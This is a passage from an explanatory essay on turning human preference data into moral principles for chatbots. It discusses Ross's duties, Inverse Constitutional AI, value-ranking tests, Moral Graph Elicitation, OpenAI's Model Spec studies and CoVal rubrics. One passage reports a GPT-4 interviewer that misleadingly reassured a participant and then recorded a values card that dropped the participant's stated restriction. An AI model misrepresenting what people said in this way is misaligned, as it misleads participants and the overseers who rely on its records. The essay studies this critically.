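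The priority vote matches the majority of respondents in six of the eight cases and fails on overtime and on the day's notice. The majority vote among principles matches them in four cases, fails on the same two, and ties on the hospital and the first aid. Its score is 6/8 if ties count as "acceptable" and 4/8 if they count as "wrong". The three principles don't specify which of these methods to use.

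Near-duplicates can change the result too. If the list also contained "Be reliable" and "Do not let friends down", the trip to the hospital would lose a majority vote by three to one, even though the two additions add almost nothing new. Removing duplicates protects against this, but someone must judge whether two principles express the same concern.

The philosopher W. D. Ross stated the older form of the problem in *The Right and the Good* (1930), with an example much like case D. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the appointment to prevent a serious accident or help its victims. Ross listed several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties, including keeping promises, making up for wrongs one has done, helping others and not harming them. Each counts for or against an act whenever it applies, but what a person ought to do depends on all the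 duties that apply and how much weight each has in the circumstances. Ross thought that some duties are generally stricter than others, and that not harming people is usually stricter than helping them. But he denied that any fixed ranking settles every conflict, so a person has to judge each case and may get it wrong.

On Ross's view, a priority vote is too rigid because the same duty can weigh more in one case than in another. For example, breaking a promise in order to help a stranger is more serious if the promise was to drive a friend to surgery than if it was to come to dinner. The word "small" in the principle about urgent help allows for this, but whoever applies the principle must still decide which promises are small.

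Ross's view also casts doubt on accuracy as a measure. "Keep your promises" counts as an error in the hospital case because most people found it acceptable to miss dinner. For Ross, the promise still mattered but something else outweighed it, which is why you owe the friend an apology or another dinner. A better test of the duty would compare cases that differ only in whether you made a promise. If people object to your staying in only when you had promised to go out, the promise makes a difference. The dinner survey can't provide this test because every case in it includes a promise.

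### The program that applies the list

Clifford and colleagues separate three roles. The discoverer proposes principles. The annotator applies each principle to each case and records which answer it favours, or that it does not apply. The executor turns the list of principles, or the annotator's records, into a final verdict. In the dinner example, the annotator has to decide whether overtime counts as "your own convenience". If overtime counts, the accuracy of the original principle about convenience falls from 2/3 to 2/4. The executor has to decide the verdict in case C.

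They tested five executors on three collections of preferences between chatbot replies. They ran six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4-mini, on each collection, for 18 set-ups in total. The lists had up to 30 principles. One executor was a language model that read the whole list and chose a reply. The other four used only the annotator's records. These were a majority vote, a priority vote, a decision tree (a flow chart learned from the training pairs) and a combination of many such trees. The table gives the average percentage of held-out choices that each executor reproduced, before and after a refinement procedure called ICAI+.

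| Executor | Original principles | After ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Combined trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the two executors (the language model and the majority vote) picked the same reply in 73 percent of pairs. Given their accuracies, they would have agreed on only about 53 percent if their errors were unrelated, so the principles clearly influence both. But in 27 percent of pairs, the verdict depended on the executor.

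The language model's higher accuracy is not necessarily a reason to prefer it, because some of that accuracy comes from values that are not on the list. The model can ignore a silly principle, interpret a vague one generously and fall back on its own idea of a good reply, as GPT-4o did in the earlier experiment when it had no list. Someone who read the thirty principles would therefore only partly understand how the system reaches its verdicts.

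A mathematical result explains the weakness of the single decision tree. Clifford and colleagues prove that for an odd number d of principles, a tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points, or 32,768 for 31 principles. To be sure of a majority, a path through the tree must check more than half of the principles, and very many combinations of principles could form one. A priority vote stops at the first principle that applies, so it needs only 2d + 1 end points, or 63 for 31 principles. A tree small enough for people to read will therefore tend to follow a few dominant principles, even when people's choices reflect many weak considerations.

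### Different models, different readings

The model used to apply the principles, called the annotator, is another source of uncertainty. Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles to all six models. The models disagreed about whether a principle applied in 17 percent of cases. When two models agreed that it applied, they agreed on which reply it favoured 72 percent of the time for the original principles and 73 percent for the refined ones. When the same model applied an original principle twice, it gave the same answer 81 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from individual models being inconsistent, but the gap of eight or nine points suggests that the models also interpret the words differently.

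So when a company switches models, a moral principle that worked well with the old model may lead to different verdicts with the new one, even though its text is unchanged. Most of these models are small or several generations old, and the weakest, GPT-5.4-nano, agreed least with the others. Stronger models may agree more, but the study does not test this.

ICAI+ tries to improve the principles before anyone applies them. It tests each candidate on up to 100 choices and discards those that rarely apply or are rarely right. If a principle is only slightly better than guessing, a model rewrites it using examples of its successes and failures, often adding an exception. One refined principle favours specific details "except when the prompt requests brevity", much as "without notice" limits the principle about convenience. The original principles for the same collection included one favouring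 "more specific hashtags".

Averaged over the 18 set-ups, the principles in the final lists covered 17 percent of held-out pairs before refinement and 50 percent after it. Their average accuracy rose only from 60 to 62 percent, but the drop in accuracy between the training pairs and the held-out pairs shrank from 12 points to less than 4. Refinement made the principles both broader and more reliable on new cases, which is unusual because broader principles tend to include more exceptions. The language model and the majority vote also agreed on 78 percent of pairs, up from 73, and their accuracies became almost equal. A developer could therefore use the majority vote, which anyone can check, and lose very little accuracy.

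ICAI+ leaves several problems unsolved. Executors still disagree on more than a fifth of the pairs, and different models interpret the refined principles no more consistently than the original ones. The large gain in coverage improved the language model's accuracy by only one point, so coverage and accuracy are poor predictors of how well a whole list will work. Very different lists can also reproduce the same choices about equally well.

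### Whether models rank values consistently

When principles conflict, developers could let the language model weigh them, as happens when it serves as executor. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models weigh values consistently enough for any ranking to describe their choices. The seven principles they used, drawn from moral psychology, were physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each question describes violations of two of these principles, and the model must choose which is morally worse.

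Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six blocks of violations, from severe to mild, and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices for each of five models, or 60 in all. They directly read the probability that each model assigned to each answer, without having it write a reply.

A ranking must be transitive, so if harming someone is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty is worse than disrespect, then harming someone must be worse than disrespect. Wasson and colleagues applied three versions of this requirement.

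| What the choices must fit | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed with at least 50% probability in every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, followed with at least 90% probability in every pair | 8 |
| A mixture of several rankings | 13 |

The third version allows a model to draw on different rankings at different times, which might suit questions on which reasonable people disagree. It still has limits. If P(x, y) is the probability that the model judges x worse than y, any mixture of rankings must satisfy

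P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

If a model always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, but is evenly split between x and z, its judgements can't come from a mixture of rankings, because every ranking in the mixture would have to place x as worse than z. The model fails the test because 1 + 1 − 0.5 is 1.5, which is over the limit of 1.

GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, passing the 50 percent test in 10 of its 12 sets and the 90 percent test in 6. No other model passed the 90 percent test more than once. A model that fails this test may still have a ranking, but it applies that ranking less consistently, so a small change in a case could reverse its advice.

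Different rankings in different blocks don't prove a fault, because Ross would expect a severe breach of loyalty to outweigh a mild lack of care. The order of the two descriptions is morally irrelevant, but changing it produced a different ranking or a different pattern of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In one block, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations with one order and as the second least bad with the other.

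Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models produced a consistent ranking, each with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the model's individual sets. An invented example shows how averaging can create an order that none of the individual sets contains.

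| Probability of judging… | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm worse than disloyalty | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Disloyalty worse than disrespect | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Harm worse than disrespect | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In set 1, harm is worse than disloyalty, disloyalty is worse than disrespect, and disrespect is worse than harm. Set 2 has the opposite cycle. The averages still give a consistent ranking of harm, disloyalty and disrespect. This is the reverse of the discursive dilemma, in which coherent individual opinions combine into an incoherent whole.

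Even the shared ranking may not reflect the models' values. People had rated the physical harms as more severe than the breaches of loyalty in every block, so the models may have just responded to worse examples. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, which current chatbots often do. Reasoning might make their choices more consistent, but Wasson and colleagues did not test this. Until someone does, a developer who relies on a model to settle conflicts between principles should present each conflict in both orders and check each verdict, because an average over many conflicts can look orderly even when the individual verdicts are inconsistent.

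## Asking for reasons and drafting guidelines from them

Inverse Constitutional AI starts from people's choices without their stated reasons, so a language model has to infer why they made them. Asking people directly removes much of the guesswork. They can propose general rules, describe what matters to them in a particular situation, or explain why they preferred one reply to another. Someone still has to turn these answers into guidance, and researchers often use a language model for much of that work.

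### Voting on general statements

The most direct approach is to ask people for general guidelines without using cases. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2023, participants use an online platform called Polis to write statements about how a chatbot should behave and to vote on one another's statements. The statements with the broadest support become the constitution that developers use to train the chatbot.

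The statement with the broadest support may not have the most votes. In this invented example, 100 voters fall into two groups that usually disagree.

| Statement | Support in group of 70 | Support in group of 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 66 (94%) | 3 (10%) | 69 |
| Y | 45 (64%) | 20 (67%) | 65 |

Simple counting can rank one statement first while a method that looks for agreement across groups ranks another first. The second method protects the smaller group from rules that only the larger group wants, but it also favours statements that each group can interpret in its own way. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, list some of the statements that emerged from Collective Constitutional AI, including "The AI should always do the right thing", "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice." Almost anyone can accept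 the first, because it leaves open what the right thing is. For the same reason, it would not help a chatbot advise someone who wants to skip a dinner.

The advantage of this approach is that people vote on the general statement itself, so no model has to infer its scope from a few cases. But the voters may themselves be thinking of only a few cases. Someone who supports "The AI should not give advice" may have medical advice in mind, though the statement also rules out suggesting a recipe.

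### Interviewing people about one question

Klingefjord and colleagues developed an alternative called Moral Graph Elicitation, which they use to find out what participants think a chatbot should consider when answering a particular question that a user might ask. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely instrumental. For example, when choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a close friend, you might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy is a value in this sense, because it is part of what you care about in the friendship.

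A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviews each participant about what they pay attention to when they make such choices. If a participant answers with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask what good thing the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so. It then writes a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The list makes vague words more specific. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards about honesty. One is about attending to the limits of the evidence for a claim, another to how a listener might misunderstand it, and the third to whether the speaker's words feel true to who they are.

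They also published the full interview with the participant whose first answer seemed the most ideological. Asked what ChatGPT should tell a Christian girl considering an abortion, the participant answered that the girl should not have one because it would be murder. The chatbot asked about the participant's own faith and decisions, and the participant described a pregnancy scare at college. The chatbot then produced a card titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

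The participant agreed only if the user was a Christian, explaining that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own faith. The chatbot replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users" and asked again. The participant answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot accepted the card without adding this limit.

The card therefore covers every religion, although the participant had repeatedly restricted it to one. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, because Klingefjord and colleagues collect cards to build shared guidance for a model. The wider card doesn't represent the participant's view, though it may well be the better policy, since few people would want a public chatbot to support only Christians. The interview brought out a restriction that a vote alone would have hidden, but the card left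 it out. A single transcript can't show how often this happens.

A participant may also end up with a card from someone else's interview. When a new card closely resembles an existing one, a model can merge them, and the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents them. In the trial, 95 percent felt that the merged card represented them well.

### Which value is wiser

Values cards can conflict, just as principles can. Klingefjord and colleagues ask participants which of two cards is wiser in a particular context. They prefer this to counting votes for each card because they think the most popular values would reflect average wisdom instead of the best available. They define card A as wiser than card B if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B. This may be because A clarifies what really mattered about B or balances B against other concerns.

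People find this hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from one card to the other. Participants read three such stories and say whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one and label it with the context. The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

One of the trial's questions came from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework. Participants agreed that moving from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" made the parent wiser. In GPT-4's story, the parent first wanted discipline for the sake of achievement and personal growth, then discovered that curiosity can be a stronger motive for both. Participants didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because these are different goods and no other card explained when each should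 come first.

The researchers find the winning card in each context with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages. An arrow adds more to a card's score if it comes from a high-scoring card. In a simple version, each card starts with 0.15 points and receives 85 percent of the score of every card that points to it. A card with several outgoing arrows splits its score between them. The following invented cards concern someone who is too tired to go to a promised dinner.

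| Card | Arrows received from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep your word | none | 0.15 |
| Protect your rest | none | 0.15 |
| Be open about your limits | Keep your word; Protect your rest | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.41 |
| Find out what your friend was counting on | Be open about your limits | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.41 = 0.49 |

The card about the friend wins with only one arrow because that arrow comes from a card that beat two others. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job through personal referrals instead of a popular vote. This method lets a good idea from a few people rank above more common ones. But the majority opinion on one story can also determine the result, and a mistake in that story can outweigh everything before it.

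A language model writes the label on each arrow, which determines where the advice applies. One label for the abortion question, "When advising someone in distress", also covers bereavement, debt and a failed exam, which participants did not consider when they judged a story about a pregnant girl. When a chatbot uses the graph, it describes the current conversation in a similar phrase and looks for the closest labels. In a published demonstration, cards from the trial guide a chatbot's advice to a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin, a subject not covered by any of the trial's questions. The advice may be good, but its link to what participants said depends on a model matching two short phrases as descriptions of the same kind of situation.

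### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three deliberately divisive questions, which were about abortion, homework and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes, and 97 percent completed a values card. The final graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, where following the arrows leads back to the starting card. The researchers ignored the arrows in that cycle.

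Participants liked the process, and 89.1 percent of those surveyed felt well represented. The researchers also showed participants their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 percent thought their card's position was fair. About 70 percent said they had learned something about other people's values. Those who began with an ideological statement were just as likely as the rest to feel that their card expressed what they cared about.

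For comparison, the researchers ran two Polis votes with 300 people each. One repeated the general question from Collective Constitutional AI, and the other asked how ChatGPT should answer the girl considering an abortion. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question. This is encouraging, but the method's inventors ran the comparison, and being asked attentive questions for 15 minutes may make people feel heard regardless of what happens to their answers. The surveys also measured opinions of the process and the graph, not of any advice a chatbot gave by following the graph.

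Another test looked at whether cards apply beyond the question that produced them. Participants saw a mixture of cards that a program had selected as closest in theme to their own, and chose the ones that would be wise for their own question. They chose 38.2 percent of the cards written for that question and 38.3 percent of those written for the other two. This suggests that a model can find some cards that people accept for a different question. It does not show that values carry over easily from one subject to another, because the selected cards from other questions were not typical.

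Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that the graph would highlight the views of people with relevant experience. In 60 conversations, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common card from these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 percent of them, or about 13. As more participants joined, this card rose to the top of the PageRank results, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. This fits the researchers' hope, but it concerns one card on one question, and most of the people with that experience had produced other cards.

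The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 writes each one to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may be responding to the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more research on how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple check would be to write stories in both directions, from discipline to curiosity and the reverse, and see whether participants approve of both.

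They also point out that the trial included only Americans, and that values which suit a human adviser may not suit a machine. For example, people may want something different from a chatbot than from a therapist. Some conflicts are about who gets their way, so there may be no wiser card that both sides can accept. The researchers suggest voting or separate personalised models for these conflicts.

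### From rankings to the Model Spec

OpenAI has used a larger study to propose changes to guidance it applies, the Model Spec, which is its public description of how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, reviewed replies to prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. All of them could read English, but they could write their explanations in their own language.

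Participants did not read the Model Spec. For each prompt, they ranked four replies and explained their ranking. Three replies came from a model instructed to represent different realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants also rated ready-made criteria for a good reply and could add their own. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts.

To compare these rankings with the Spec, the researchers gave the Spec to GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, and asked it to rank the same replies accordingly. Participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

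The 80 percent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI warns that the ranker had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it read the text. Findeis and colleagues had the same problem when GPT-4o predicted people's choices better without a list of principles than with one. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the ranker's earlier training. Asking it to rank the replies without the Spec would show how much. OpenAI also selected the prompts, and a different selection could raise or lower the figure.

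The researchers then tried two ways to turn the disagreements into proposed changes.

| | Automated loop | Researcher-led loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the change | A reasoning model, from rankings and explanations that conflict with the Spec | A researcher, after reading participants' responses as a whole |
| How they check it | The ranker applies the revised Spec, and changes that bring it closer to participants' rankings survive | A reasoning model decides whether participants' explanations support the change, oppose it or do not address it |
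| Main strength | Handles very large numbers of responses | Notices indirect meanings and allows creative reasoning |
| Main weakness | Misses subtleties and depends on how the ranker reads the Spec | Becomes impractical as the number of participants grows |

In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to attend to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated loop missed. A user may hint at suicide without ever mentioning it, and a rule that covers only explicit statements would miss that user. The better rule here was broader than the literal wording of the conversation, so a drafter who is wary of overgeneralising should still look beyond the surface details of a case.

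The researchers ran two versions of the automated loop. In one, the model read large batches of conversations to find common patterns, and in the other it examined a single conversation in depth. The two versions produced substantially overlapping proposals. This suggests that the number of conversations the model read at once did not matter much, but the overlap could also reflect the model's own tendencies.

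Both checks leave the scope of a new rule largely untested. In the automated loop, a change can improve agreement for the wrong reason, as the rule in favour of redundant information did in AlpacaEval. In the researcher-led loop, an explanation can support the purpose of a change without supporting its full wording. If a participant writes, "This speech is fine because it is addressed to everybody," that supports allowing political speeches for a general audience, but it doesn't show what the participant thinks of a speech for a party that wants to abolish elections. OpenAI concedes that deciding whether explanations of particular conversations support a more general update "is not an exact science".

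OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the study, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. The new text keeps this condition, requires the content to be for an unspecified or broad audience, and states that the rule applies to any political topic or subject, including a specific politician, party or campaign.

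The last addition covers every political topic, although participants had judged only replies to selected prompts. It may still be a good rule, because a company that wants an even-handed chatbot has reason to treat all parties alike. But that reason comes from a commitment to neutrality that OpenAI already had. The participants' rankings showed that the old wording was unclear, but they were not enough to show that the new wording should have no exceptions.

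OpenAI also declined or postponed some changes that participants supported. According to OwnYourAI, many participants wanted the model to produce more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI rejected this because it could allow political targeting of individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this was in line with its intentions but needed more research and safeguards first.

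These decisions are defensible because a participant who ranks four replies sees one user and one request, while a company has to consider what happens when millions of people make similar requests. A single tailored message may be harmless, but a million of them could distort an election. OpenAI notes that participants judged replies in isolation and did not weigh trade-offs, such as the one between allowing erotica and protecting children. A preference about one reply is therefore weak evidence for a policy. The evidence is equally weak for the changes that OpenAI adopted, although clarifying a rule carries less risk than permitting something new.

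OpenAI's staff reviewed all the proposals, and the company was less willing to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority. The participants never saw the final proposals, so OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. The study gives good evidence of how participants ranked particular replies, but much weaker evidence that they would endorse the resulting proposals.

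### Criteria that stay with one prompt

OpenAI's researchers later used the same responses to build rubrics, which are less general than a rule in the Model Spec because each lists criteria for grading replies to one particular prompt. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the collection in *CoVal*. It covers 986 prompts and contains about 15,000 criteria.

In the original study, participants had rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt on a scale from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant the reply should meet the criterion, a negative rating meant the reply should avoid it, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Language models then removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as a requirement to both be neutral and take a side.

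The full version of CoVal keeps all the remaining criteria, even when they conflict, with an average of about 15 per prompt. The core version has four criteria for about 95 percent of the prompts and two or three for the rest. A language model produces them by rewriting every criterion as something a reply should do, merging criteria that express the same idea, and selecting highly rated ones that are compatible with one another. People review the results.

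One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. The table compares the core version with some of the criteria that had a positive average rating.

| Full version, shortened | Core version |
|---|---|
| Neither praise nor condemn the practice | Kept |
| Present verifiable economic advantages | Kept |
| Use simple analogies, such as a small business | Kept |
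| Assess the possible benefits and harms for women | Reduced to mentioning the effect on gender equality |
| Point out patriarchal power and drawbacks for women | No separate criterion |
| Include relevant Islamic context | Dropped |
| Give only the advantages, without moral or religious comment | Dropped |

The participants disagreed about whether a reply should raise concerns that the user had not asked about. Someone who wanted only the economic advantages would object to the core criterion on gender equality, while someone who wanted an account of patriarchal power might find a brief mention inadequate. The core version is a compromise, but a reader who sees only the four criteria would not know there had been a dispute. The criterion about analogies has little to do with what divided the participants, but it survived, perhaps because it conflicts with nothing.

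Distillation can also remove an exception. Another prompt is about whether universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help the US economy. Under one criterion in the full rubric, the model should stay neutral unless there is overwhelming evidence for one side. The core rubric leaves out this exception and calls for thorough arguments for and against so that users can reach their own conclusions. If overwhelming evidence later emerged, the person who wrote the original criterion would want the model to report a conclusion, but the core rubric would still reward a balanced list.

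Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They also released the full version so that others can see what the distillation removed.

Even the full version requires choices about whose ratings count. To score a reply, Hitzig and colleagues add up the contributions of all the criteria that it meets, then divide by the highest possible total. Each criterion contributes

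average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

The fourth root gives only slightly more weight to criteria with more raters. If 16 people rate a criterion and the average is 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 contributes just as much, 10 × 1 = 10 points. Every criterion that a participant added has only one rating, because participants did not see what others had written. The average of 5 could also come from a sharply divided group, with twelve people rating the criterion 10 and four rating it −10.

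### How well the rubrics predict people's rankings

Hitzig and colleagues tested the rubrics on new replies to 140 of the prompts, with 982 participants: 685 from the original study and 297 newcomers from 31 countries. For each prompt, the researchers started with the reply the original participants had ranked highest. A model rewrote it up to three times to meet additional criteria from the rubric. The model also made a second version, using the same number of rewrites, that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. Participants ranked the original and the two rewritten versions without having to score them against any criteria.

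The generic rewrite is a useful control, since people might prefer the rubric-based version to the original simply because a model had polished it.

| Measure | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Individual comparisons in which the person preferred the higher-scoring reply | A little over 60% | 50% |
| Agreement with the participants' combined ranking, full version | .75 | .50 |
| Agreement with the participants' combined ranking, core version | .76 | .50 |

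The lower figure is for individuals, who often disagree, while the other two are for the group's combined ranking. Suppose that in every pair of replies, 70 percent of people prefer the same reply, and the rubric picks the majority's choice in 75 percent of pairs. It then matches an individual's choice with probability 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30, which is 0.60. A rubric can therefore predict the group's preferences fairly well and still be wrong about 40 percent of individual choices.

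The rubrics worked better when the difference between two scores was large, and did little better than chance when it was small. They also worked for the newcomers, again with a success rate of a little over 60 percent. This is good evidence that the criteria capture something that people other than their writers care about in replies to the same prompts.

The core version did about as well as the full one, and the two versions put pairs of replies in the same order about 90 percent of the time. The criteria missing from the core version may still matter, because the researchers compared both versions with the combined ranking, which also hides minority views. If a fifth of the participants strongly objected to a reply, a rubric that left out their objections could still match the combined ranking perfectly.

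An example from *CoVal* raises further doubts about the core criteria. A parent asks for help in talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion requires a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions. Another requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are morally and socially as legitimate as heterosexual ones. These are hard to combine, although the distillation was supposed to keep only compatible criteria. GPT-5-Chat also received full marks for both, even though its suggested script leaves a blank after "In our family, we believe", which the parent could fill with the opposite of what the second criterion requires. As with the lists of principles that Clifford and colleagues tested, the result depends on how a model interprets the wording.

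The most important difference from the Model Spec is that each rubric applies to only one prompt. The criteria for universal basic income, for example, are not meant to cover taxes or immigration. This makes overgeneralising much harder, although a rubric can still misrepresent the people who judged its prompt. It also offers no guidance on prompts that nobody has judged.

Anyone who wants general advice from the 986 rubrics would still have to decide which criteria extend to other cases. A general rule to "stay neutral on contested subjects" would fit the prompts on polygyny, where the core criteria include neutrality, and basic income, where they include presenting both sides. It could give poor guidance on another prompt, from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to know how to avoid hiring them without being sued. In the full version of that rubric, participants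 supported both a neutral, non-judgemental tone and a clear moral objection. The core version contains neither. Under it, the model should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, describe the business advantages of including women and avoid encouraging job advertisements aimed at men.

### Public input in the current Model Spec

OpenAI had consulted the public before its August 2025 study. In February 2025, when it released an earlier version of the Model Spec, it reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the behaviour of its models and proposed rules. It said early findings had directly informed some changes, but that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

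OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how public input fits into the usual process for revising the document. Public feedback reaches the company through forms, published criticism and organised studies, and OpenAI credits it with many changes since the first version. Other changes come from internal testing, new safety policies and new products. Anyone at the company can propose a revision, but a group of staff from different departments approves the final text, and participants in the studies have no vote.

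OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also removes much of the detailed style guidance and adds a section on using context to understand what people want. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models increasingly need to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. It is unclear whether answers from the public influenced this revision or the choice of the five values.

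## Why the same answers support different rules

Poor samples, careless wording and models that misread people's reasons can all produce bad rules. But suppose the eight majority verdicts in the dinner survey are exactly right, and a careful model looks for a rule that fits every one of them. It could write either of these:

- *The need rule*: missing the dinner is acceptable if someone else needs or requires you, or if you gave notice.
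- *The control rule*: missing the dinner is acceptable if the cause was outside your control, or if you gave notice.

Under both rules, the hospital, the first aid, the overtime and the day's notice are acceptable, but the better invitation, the evening in and the unreliable friend are not. The lapse of memory is also unacceptable under both if forgetting counts as something you could have prevented.

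If your car breaks down on the way and your phone is dead, the control rule excuses you, but the need rule does not, because nobody else needed you. If you left a tap running and your neighbour needs help with the flood, only the need rule excuses you.

The two rules use three features between them, which can combine in eight ways.

| Someone needs you | Outside your control | Notice given | Survey cases | Majority verdict |
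|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | C, D, E | Acceptable |
| No | No | Yes | G | Acceptable |
| No | No | No | A, B, F, H | Wrong |
| No | Yes | No | None (the breakdown) | Unknown |
| Yes | No | No | None (the flood) | Unknown |
| Three other combinations | | Yes | None | Unknown |

The survey settles three combinations and leaves five open. A rule can go either way on each of the five, so 2⁵ = 32 different rules fit all the verdicts. Many of them are absurd, such as one under which a hospital visit stops being an excuse if you gave notice of it. It seems safe to assume that an additional excuse never makes missing the dinner worse. This assumption removes 28 of the 32 rules and leaves four: the need rule, the control rule, a rule that accepts either excuse, and a rule that demands both. (All four also accept notice.)

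Need and lack of control always occur together in the survey, so a hundred answers about the breakdown would help someone choose among the four rules far more than a million more answers about the same eight cases, which would not help at all. But real situations have far more than three features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, and eight cases can settle at most eight of them.

### Goodman's problem

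The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in the 1950s with an invented colour word, "grue". *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) gives a version in which the word applies to anything that looks green if examined up to today or looks blue if examined later. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the same observations fit both the prediction that an emerald examined tomorrow will look green and the prediction that it will look blue.

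Nobody expects blue emeralds, and Goodman's explanation was that people have used "green" successfully in many predictions and have never used "grue". The choice between the two words therefore depends on how people have used them as well as on the emeralds. A moral version of grue would be "Follow the need rule until the end of this year and reverse it afterwards." It fits all eight verdicts, but we reject it because we already believe the date makes no moral difference.

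The need rule and the control rule are harder to separate because both use familiar moral ideas. People say "She needed me" and "I couldn't help it", and expect others to accept either as an excuse. Rawls wanted principles to be simple, but these two are about equally simple. If a model writes down only one of them, the choice comes from something other than the eight verdicts, probably the habits of moral phrasing it learned in training.

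### How many exceptions a clean record allows

One response is to allow that a rule may have exceptions and estimate how common they are. Suppose a fraction e of the cases that a rule covers are exceptions. In n cases drawn at random, the chance of meeting no exception is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the usual 95 percent upper bound on the exception rate:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

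| Cases checked, all fitting the rule | Upper bound on the exception rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

In the dinner survey, "Do not break a promise for your own convenience without notice" was right in both cases it covered. Even if those cases had been drawn at random, the rule could still fail in up to 78 percent of similar cases. This matters in practice because the principles that Clifford and colleagues tested were often right on every one of a couple of pairs but averaged only 59 percent accuracy on new ones. A rule that fails 41 percent of the time will still get both of two random cases right about 35 percent of the time.

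The formula also assumes that somebody stated the rule before looking at the cases. A model that extracts rules instead proposes many candidates and keeps those that fit. If it proposes 100 rules that are no better than tossing a coin, and each covers two cases, about 25 will fit both cases by chance. A cautious correction for m candidates is to replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/m. With 100 candidates, 59 clean cases then give a bound of 12 percent instead of 5, and a 5 percent bound requires 149 clean cases.

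More cases do not help if people chose them for being dramatic or disputed, because the bound applies only to the kind of case sampled. Suppose a researcher collects 59 emergencies in which somebody broke a promise to help another person, finds that most people accept every one, and writes the rule "You may break a promise to help someone." The exception rate for emergencies is probably below 5 percent. But suppose that in daily life, 95 of every 100 cases of breaking a promise to help someone involve small favours, like helping a colleague move a sofa, and that people reject the excuse in 40 percent of those. The rule then fails in at least 38 percent of the cases it covers.

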